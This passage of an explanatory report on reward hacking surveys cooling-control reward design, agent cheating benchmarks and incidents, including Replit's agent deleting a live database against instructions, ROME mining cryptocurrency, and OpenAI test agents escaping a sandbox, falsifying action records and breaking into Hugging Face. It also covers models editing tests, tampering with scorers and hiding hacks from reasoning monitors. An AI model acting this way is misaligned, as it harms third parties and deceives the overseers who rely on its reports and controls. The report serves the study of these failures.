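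Other results come from simulations. In *Optimal control of a data center chilled water plant*, a reinforcement learning controller saved 15.4 per cent of monthly energy compared with fixed rules, while a conventional predictive controller saved 15.9 per cent. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that their controller saved about 10 per cent more than the best alternative during spring and autumn in a simulated data centre. It also had the smallest temperature violations of the controllers they compared.

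### When temperature counts for too little

Many cooling agents have a temperature penalty in their reward instead of a separate constraint, so the penalty's weight affects how far over the limit they let the temperature go. Suppose letting the air run one degree over its limit saves 4 kilowatts, a second degree saves 3 more, a third saves 2, and a fourth saves 1. The agent earns one point for each kilowatt saved and loses w points for each degree over the limit.

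| Penalty per degree (w) | Degrees over the limit | Energy saved by exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 kW |
| 2.5 | 2 | 7 kW |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 kW |

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in a test case of a building with a heat pump. The weight on the comfort penalty determined how much comfort the controllers gave up to save energy. This weight and the choice between a penalty and a hard constraint affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did. Controllers with hard constraints used more energy than those with the heaviest penalty, but violated the comfort limits less.

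In a data centre, the incentive to cut back on cooling can be strong. Zhan and colleagues note that a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so running it at 80 per cent of full speed saves almost half its energy. Their reward balances energy savings against a penalty of ln(1 + e^(T − L)) at each sensor, where T is the temperature and L is the limit. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and about 5 at five degrees above it. On a small test system with 22 servers, they multiplied the penalty's weight by 5 and by 10. The air stayed below the limit every time and energy use changed little, but they didn't try a smaller weight.

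On the same test system, two rival learning methods kept energy use low but exceeded the temperature limit, which Zhan and colleagues call unacceptable. Of these results on real equipment, this is the clearest example of learned controllers giving up temperature safety while saving energy. However, the limit was a strict 22°C, and exceeding it didn't mean that servers were close to damage.

A penalty can also stop working when the heat becomes severe. *DCoPilot* (2026) includes a reward function that generative AI wrote for a data centre. It subtracts 0.2 for each degree away from the target temperature and, if power is in watts, 0.5 for each 100 kilowatts. The agent therefore gains reward by allowing a one-degree error if that saves more than 40 kilowatts. The total reward also cannot fall below −1. At a constant 100 kilowatts, it reaches that floor when the room is 7.5 degrees off target,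 and further heating does not reduce it.

In most of these designs, the agent would ignore heat rather than exploit it. It gains reward by running the fans less, and would gain just as much if the servers stayed cool. But heat itself could increase the reward if the reward counts the servers' power use as well as the cooling system's. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025) describes a cooling agent that loses one point of reward for each 100 kilowatts the whole data centre uses, with an optional penalty for unsafe temperatures.

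Suppose the servers use 500 kilowatts and the cooling uses 30, so the agent loses 5.3 points at each step. If it lets the servers get hot enough to throttle, their power might fall to 400 and the cooling to 20, and the agent would lose only 4.2. It would gain 1.1 points because the servers were doing less work. Any temperature penalty below 1.1 points per step would still leave the agent with a higher score than if it had kept the servers cool.

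This is a deduction from the formula. The agent in *DCcluster-Opt* would have difficulty making servers throttle because it can't set the target air temperature above a fixed limit, such as 27°C, at which servers with working fans shouldn't normally need to throttle. It would also have to train in a simulator that slows down hot servers, or it would never see the gain.

Rewarding an agent for lowering a ratio can create a similar incentive. Data-centre engineers often divide cooling energy by server energy and treat a lower ratio as better. Suppose warmer air cuts cooling power from 20 to 18 kilowatts but makes the servers' own fans work harder, raising server power from 500 to 510 kilowatts. The ratio falls from 4% to about 3.5%, even though total power rises by 8 kilowatts. Zhan and colleagues use this kind of ratio to report their results, but not as the agent's reward.

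Correcting dangerous actions before they take effect seems to work better than penalizing them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews work in which combining this method with training on examples of good control led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward did. The combination still saved substantial power.

### From throttling to fire

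If an agent overheats hardware, the most plausible result is throttling, because that requires only a heavy workload and too little cooling. A loss of service is also plausible, especially if the agent controls the cooling for a whole room. Both would result from protections working as intended.

Software usually can't permanently damage hardware without another factor, such as a hidden defect like the ones in EVGA's graphics cards. Long periods of high temperature can also shorten components' lives without triggering a shut-off. Industrial machines may be more vulnerable than processors if the software that runs them also enforces their safety limits.

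Computation could normally start a fire only if throttling, power limits, automatic shut-off, and fuses or circuit breakers all failed. If three protections each failed independently once in 1,000 dangerous events, all three would fail together once in a billion, but real protections can share a weakness. A sensor that reads five degrees too low could give the wrong temperature to the cooling agent, the program that checks its actions and the room's alarm. Luo and colleagues found that sensors in their buildings drifted out of calibration over time. A processor's own temperature sensor would still work if a shared sensor drifted, which is a good reason to keep it separate.

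An agent rewarded for completed work has little to gain from destroying the machines that do it, but an agent rewarded only for low power use could gain from destroying them, because a burnt-out server draws no power.

There is no well-known case of an AI agent overheating hardware because the heat increased its reward. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a company has little reason to publicize such a failure and might record it as an ordinary cooling fault.

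## Tests of language-model agents

Tests of how often AI agents misbehave now mostly use *language-model agents*. In these agents, a language model reads instructions and writes text, and the software around it carries out some of that text as actions, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. The model then reads the result and chooses its next step. An agent that can type any command can take far more actions than a program that plays Go. Its model has also already trained on a lot of text about how computers, tests and people work.

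Some of these tests measure how often an agent gets a good score by a route the designers didn't intend, and others measure how often it does harm outside its task. An agent can do one without the other. For example, it might fake a result without touching anyone else's files, or delete someone's files without raising its score. An exploited side effect requires both a change outside the task and a higher score because of that change.

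*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that a model receives no reward for its results in an evaluation. A model that cheats in an evaluation is probably repeating behavior that raised its reward in training.

### Cheating when the model can see the scorer

METR ran an early version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, on two sets of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of HCAST runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies at least 30 per cent of runs, and it cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring program, which may explain the difference. Its tasks may also have been harder.

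In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. The program it submitted fetched the answer that the scorer had already computed and stopped the scorer from measuring the true running time. Fetching the answer is specification gaming, and interfering with the timing is reward tampering. In both cases the agent targeted the scorer directly, which is quite different from a scheduler that gains reward through a side effect such as heat.

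The agent OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game had no way to represent what its designers wanted, but that doesn't explain o3's cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for writing a fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

METR then added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the instructions said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. The people METR paid to attempt its tasks also had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable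 way.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarizes a test by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade told each model to win a game of chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for it. The model o3 hacked the game's software in 88 per cent of its runs, including by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Yudkowsky's list of ways to win a real game of chess included switching the pieces, and editing the board file is the digital equivalent. The models had no honest way to win, so the experiment is weak evidence of what they do when honest work would succeed.

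### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Cheating is often hard to distinguish from an ingenious solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from two public benchmarks and alters the tests that check the code. One task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written description if it conflicts with the tests, so an agent whose program passes the altered test has broken the instructions.

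The harder tasks come from SWE-bench, where the agent must fix a fault in a real software project with many files. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of these tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests after being told not to, while others wrote code that recognized the test inputs.

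Small changes to the instructions could greatly reduce cheating. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1 per cent under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. On the harder tasks, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 per cent to 54 per cent.

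These results seem inconsistent with METR's, where warnings had almost no effect. One possible reason is that the strict prompt gave the model something else to do as well as forbidding cheating. Another experiment by Zhong and colleagues fits this explanation. When agents could end a task by flagging it for a person, cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

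Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but did not stop them from writing special-case code. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised honest success on SWE-bench from 80 to 83 per cent and cheating on the contradictory version from 33 to 38 per cent.

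### A cheat in a teammate's work

Agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used the ImpossibleBench problems to test whether cheating spreads this way. Its 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every agent had a rule against writing code to fit particular test inputs, and could abandon the task and explain why. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

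| What a GPT-5.6 Luna agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all | 34% |

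The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But the jump from 6 to 44 per cent is large, and one sentence about how acceptance worked was enough to cause it, before any agent had seen anyone cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take a cheat marked as accepted as permission to cheat, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. They can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why some copied even a rejected cheat. The experiments partly support both explanations. Changing only the label greatly changed how often agents cheated, but they cheated more often than an agent working alone whatever the label.

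Seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat, but the effect was partly temporary. Agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

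Warnings worked better before the system had accepted the cheat than after. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat beforehand and the record had no labels, 20 per cent of agents cheated. The same warning given afterwards left the rate at 82 per cent.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a working team.

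### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many monitors look for cheating in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. METR designed such a monitor, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. The flagged reasoning did discuss cheating, in terse but readable language. In 2025, METR warned against subtracting reward whenever the monitor flags something, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect.

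Google later saw this happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and contributed to no released model. According to measurements from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning as training went on, while hacking-related features became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

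If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, hacking came up in the model's reasoning about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the first run. The model in that run would have seemed to be improving to anyone who judged it only by its reasoning.

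METR prefers to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scorer, without punishing the model for what it wrote. Researchers took the same approach with evolved programs, and in both cases they can repair only the flaws they find.

### Harmless instructions that lead to harm

In programming tests, an agent can rarely damage anything except the test itself. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies *computer-use agents*, which operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a new account with restricted access, and the agent weakens the login settings for the whole machine.

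Such failures are rare in ordinary use, so Jones and colleagues built a system to search for them:

1. It takes a harmless task from OSWorld, a public collection of desktop tasks. A language model examines the starting screen and proposes a harm that could plausibly happen, together with a slightly reworded instruction that makes it more likely.
2. Three other models score the proposal. The instruction must sound like a real request, have a safe interpretation and not ask for the harm.
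3. The agent carries out the instruction. One model summarizes its actions from screenshots, and another decides whether it did harm and how severe the harm was.
4. If it did none, the system uses what happened to revise the wording, which must pass the same checks before another attempt. It makes up to ten attempts.

The search began from 361 pairs of a proposed harm and a reworded instruction, based on 66 tasks. The table gives the share of these pairs that led to harm when GPT-5 revised the instructions. "Serious" means the evaluating model rated the harm high or critical.

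| Agent | Operating-system tasks: any harm | Serious | Tasks across applications: any harm | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 10.1% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 13.2% | 67.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 15.0% | 86.7% | 15.3% |

These rates measure how often a search succeeded, and an ordinary user would see harm much less often. If each of ten attempts had an independent 12 per cent chance of causing harm, at least one would do so about 72 per cent of the time. The real attempts were not independent, because each revision drew on earlier failures. Most successes needed at least one revision.

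For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs. This control is sensible but weak, because a harm that occurs in one run out of ten has a 59 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the five.

The automatic evaluator also made mistakes. Three researchers checked a sample of the harms it reported and confirmed 79.5 per cent of them. If the same proportion held for all the reported harms, Haiku's rate would fall from 72.5 per cent to about 58 per cent. The researchers agreed with 98 per cent of the "no harm" verdicts they checked, so the evaluator seldom missed a harm.

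Many of the instructions also caused harm when given to other agents. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had confirmed as causing harm in the two Claude models and tested each one three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35 and 54 per cent of the instructions caused harm at least once.

In many of the failures, the agent received a vague request, such as to clean something up, and deleted too much. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably preserve data or limit the scope of their changes unless someone tells them to. They attribute this to agents misreading the user's intentions. Nothing suggests that the excess deletions improved a score, so these agents resemble the robot that breaks a vase more than the scheduler that overheats a rack.

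### When the harm brings a gain

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test that is more like the scheduler example. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

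Deleting the file served the agent's goal by freeing space. The agent would have freed just as much if the other team had kept a copy elsewhere, so that team's loss was irrelevant to the goal. If the agent had instead needed computing time, and the other team's jobs had stopped for lack of the file, the loss would have helped the agent by freeing that time.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes tasks designed to link harm with gain. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, with no special training, each hacked successfully on more than half the tasks where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight.

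*Appendices supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking* includes a scenario in which an AI system in charge of a drone survey could raise its reward by having a fire started, much like the overheating example. In the printed response, the model rejects arson and recommends flying the survey as planned.

The tasks are synthetic and similar in structure, and nobody's property was at risk. They also give the model a harmful way to earn reward, whereas the scheduler had to discover that heat increased its reward. They therefore provide evidence about premise 4, whether an agent will choose a harmful route to reward, but little evidence about premise 3, whether it would find one unaided.

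### What models learn from cheating in training

The same study also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. This raised its rate of successful hacking from 28 to 78 per cent on tasks that involved serious harm. Training it only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23 to 50 per cent on tasks that required evading oversight. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini changed less.

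Vaid cites several studies, including 2025 work from Anthropic, in which reward hacking learned in training spread to unrelated tasks. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

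A model has to find a cheat before training can reinforce it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to produce cheating by reinforcement learning in open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. An exploit in a programming task usually takes several correct steps, and a small model may never try them all.

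Reinforcement learning appears to make models that can find exploits more likely to use them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks that require a series of tools and offer tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. A model closely related to that version, but without the same reinforcement learning, had a much lower rate on the same tasks.

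Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a more direct test of Turner's question of whether trained models come to want reward itself. They used invented documents to teach a model that its grader favoured one thing and that another authority, such as the user or the law, favoured something else. They repeated this with versions of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning to see whether it came to side with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not reproduce the shift towards the grader. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a model that seeks to please its grader, which agrees with Turner's revised view.

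### Do newer models cheat less?

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more often on the SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. That same year, METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, compares 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 hacked 45 per cent. An instruction not to hack lowered Mythos Preview's rate to 20 per cent and Opus 4.6's to 37.5 per cent. On impossible computer-use tasks, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent with the same kind of instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24 to 31.6 per cent.

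By December 2026, cheating rates differed more between companies than between model generations. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time. InternetUA reports 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8 per cent. These are all recent models, so capability alone can't explain the spread. Differences in training probably explain much of it.

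How often an agent cheats depends on both its ability to find shortcuts and its willingness to use them, so it helps to consider the two separately. For example, a model that notices a shortcut in 10 per cent of runs and uses it in 80 per cent of those runs would cheat in 8 per cent of all runs. A stronger model that notices the shortcut in 90 per cent of runs but uses it in only 5 per cent of those would cheat in 4.5 per cent. If pressure or a bad example doubled both models' willingness, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, the rates would rise to 10 and 9 per cent, and the stronger model's advantage would almost disappear.

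In Vaid's comparison of models, a single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of cheating from 17 to 58 per cent and the older GPT-4.1's from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, Hu and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.7 copy teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had trouble carrying them out.

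There is less evidence on collateral harm. In the search by Jones and colleagues, the more capable Opus 4.5 caused harm from a larger share of starting points than Haiku, although the two were tested on different samples. They also tested Claude 4.6 Opus on 30 of the most severe cases. The automatic evaluator found harm in 80 per cent of the operating-system cases and 70 per cent of the others, an improvement on 93 and 90 per cent for Opus 4.5, but the sample is small. Gray Swan reports low rates for the newest models, but its measure combines tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary, so those rates don't show how often the models cause collateral harm.

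### What a test can miss

Finding no cheating in a small test does not rule out a low rate of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in 84 runs, but even if those runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. The runs were repeated attempts at a smaller number of problems, so the uncertainty is greater. Low rates also matter when an agent is used often, since one that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 tasks.

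Researchers don't always agree on what counts as reward hacking. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it was unclear whether looking for absent answers is cheating. Vaid counted a general formula that happened to fit the faulty test as honest work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at recognizing hacks in clear cases, and that extra hidden tests added little. Automatic judges do worse on less tidy material. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheats on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent in large software projects. Asking the model whether it cheated is no substitute for these checks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every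 model it tested for cheating had attempted it, and that models did not reliably report doing so.

A model may behave worse or better in an artificial task than in real work. METR suggests that a model may treat a puzzle as a game in which any trick is fair. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. The material on the drone survey includes the remark that the scenario is "a clear test of whether I will engage in harmful behavior". METR thought its story about scientists was contrived enough for o3 to tell that it wasn't real, so even the 14 cheating runs don't establish what o3 would do if it believed the stakes were real.

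Unplanned side effects are also hard to test for because evaluators usually run agents in a sealed copy of a computer, with no other users to disturb and no cooling system to overload. The shared storage in Gray Swan's scenario was at risk only because someone had thought to include another team's file. Bird and Layzell saw the same limit in simulations, which contain only what their designers put in.

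## Reports from training runs and deployed agents

Agents on real networks can affect machines, accounts and bookings that a sealed test leaves out. Most of the evidence about these effects comes from case reports written afterwards by people who ran the agent, suffered the harm or investigated it. These reports are often vague about what the agent stood to gain, which makes it hard to tell incidental harm from a side effect the agent exploited.

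### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and posting about it publicly. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it then ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

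The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

The loss of the records was incidental harm, because it did nothing to advance the application. The reason the agent ran the command is less certain. The agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action whether or not the explanation is true. The instruction to change nothing was also only text, so the agent could still run the command that erased the data.

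*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a more deliberate test of such agents. The agents ran in a live laboratory environment with email accounts, a chat service, stored files, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes trying to manipulate them. In some of the paper's eleven case studies, agents took destructive actions on their own systems, used up resources without limit or obeyed people who weren't their owners. In several, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, much as Replit's agent was wrong about the backup.

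Most of these failures also look like incidental harm. When an agent obeys a stranger, the damage may serve the stranger's purpose but doesn't help the agent with its own task. The researchers were looking for failures, and some were provoking them, so eleven cases in two weeks are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

A team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a language model, to carry out software tasks. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing large amounts of calculation.

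The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred over several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the violations. In one case, it opened a connection to an outside machine that could bypass the firewall. It also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training.

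Nobody had asked for this, and the tasks didn't require it. The team says the mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and created legal risks, but doesn't say how much it mined or how many episodes involved mining. It's unclear whether the model was ROME, because the account appears in the paper's section on collecting training data, where several language models generated example runs, though the account also refers to reinforcement learning.

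The agent may have learned to do these things because they led to reward. This seems unlikely for the mining, because tests checked the agent's work on the programming tasks, and mining cryptocurrency doesn't help a program pass its tests. It is more plausible for the outside connection, which might have given the agent software or answers that it couldn't otherwise get. Training can also reinforce a useless action by accident if the action happens to come before a success. Over many episodes such accidents should roughly cancel out, so they would explain a few odd runs better than a steady habit.

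A second interpretation is that the agent was gathering resources as a step towards some other goal. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with "convergent instrumental goals", such as acquiring money or computing power, which would help with almost any final goal. *Let It Flow* uses a similar term, "instrumental side effects", for the behaviours. However, an instrumental action has to serve some goal, and the paper doesn't identify one for the mining.

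The mining could also have been a by-product with no purpose. Intruders often install mining programs on servers they have broken into, and language models are trained on many accounts of this, so a model exploring a server might reproduce the pattern. Or a file or software package the agent came across might have contained mining code or instructions to run it. The logs are evidence against an intruder working alone, but they don't rule out the possibility that such a file or package prompted the agent to mine.

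Records that the team could have kept would help to separate these readings.

| Reading | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned route to reward | Mining raises scores and becomes more common during training | Rewards for each episode, and reruns with mining blocked |
| Resource-seeking subgoal | The agent plans to use the coins, and mines more when resources are short | The agent's written reasoning, control of the coins, and reruns with ample resources |
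| By-product | Mining has no connection with scores or needs | Reruns with the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and with suspicious files removed |

If the earlier model mined just as often, reinforcement learning probably didn't teach the behavior, but the model could still have been seeking resources. If mining became more common with training, that might be because the agent had become better at using tools in general.

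Based on the published facts, the mining best fits the category of incidental harm, though confidence in this is low. It would count as an exploited side effect if blocking it lowered the agent's reward. *Let It Flow* reports no sign that the agent altered its own scoring, so there is no reason to call the mining tampering.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attack had come from its own models during an internal test.

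The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. To prove success, it must retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages through a shared service that supplied software packages, then exploited a weakness in that service to reach the internet. They found other people's login details exposed online and used them to help break into Hugging Face.

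Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no tampering with its public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. In a later technical report, OpenAI added that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories.

In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were trying to obtain solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Its three investigators, one of them from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts.

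The agents had worked out how to calculate the flag without carrying out the required attack. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would examine a record of their actions and reject any flag obtained another way. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not set up that check, and according to METR, the agents could have achieved a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

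The break-in therefore fits the definition of an exploited side effect poorly. The agents caused it because they expected it to help them get a passing score, but METR found no sign that it did, and preventing it would not have made the calculated flags any less valid. Other parts of the incident are easier to classify:

- **Incidental harm.** In early July, heavy traffic from the agents put the package service out of action. The outage did nothing to improve their scores.
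- **Attempted reward tampering.** Agents tried to interfere with the scoring program, falsify the records of their own actions and replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version. METR found falsified records in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small trials, and no general method that defeated the scorer.
- **An exploited side effect.** Using the package service could leave traces that other agents could see. In May, during training, an agent trying to reach the internet left a file there by accident. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note asking for a file it needed. OpenAI says that training reinforced the use of improvised channels like this.

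### Why the agents joined in

METR found that the models generally recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were inclined to help one another. Before METR published its findings, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating.

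METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their motives. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications closely.

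Impossible tasks were an important cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI says that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents given longer to reason were also more likely to take part.

OpenAI looked for the origins of the behaviour in its training records. One agent had to recreate a program it couldn't see. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the program and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The rate of such probing rose over the part of a training run that OpenAI examined.

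These records support the claim that training favours whatever has brought reward. They also bear on Alex Turner's question of whether a trained agent would seek reward by methods it had never tried. The agents were plainly adapting old methods to a new obstacle. Breaking into a company to study a scorer goes well beyond anything in the published training examples, but one agent in training had already used an exposed login to search Hugging Face for a missing file.

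Other behaviour is harder to explain as an agent pursuing its own score. Some agents risked failing their tasks, or ended their runs early, so that other agents could learn how the scorer responded. Many thought they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose, but the sacrifice still brought them no reward. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks this habit spread to unofficial channels.

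### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI had switched off several protections to measure the models' full hacking ability. It had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and removed the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models also ran without the standing instructions used in OpenAI's products, and without a second model to review risky actions.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that was trained to be highly persistent and that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available in a version with the usual safeguards.

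The incident is therefore poor evidence of how a customer's agent would behave. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These are the company's own preliminary results, but they suggest the missing protections made a large difference.

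The incident is still relevant even though some protections had been removed, because they were there to discourage or block the behaviour, and removing them didn't create the incentive to cheat. Developers also run models without some of these protections during training and testing, and in this case doing so harmed another company. METR estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. A hundredfold reduction would still have left seven, and a single agent found the login details and shared them with the others.

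The test also limits the inference. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something, so hacking something else was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent given an ordinary task.

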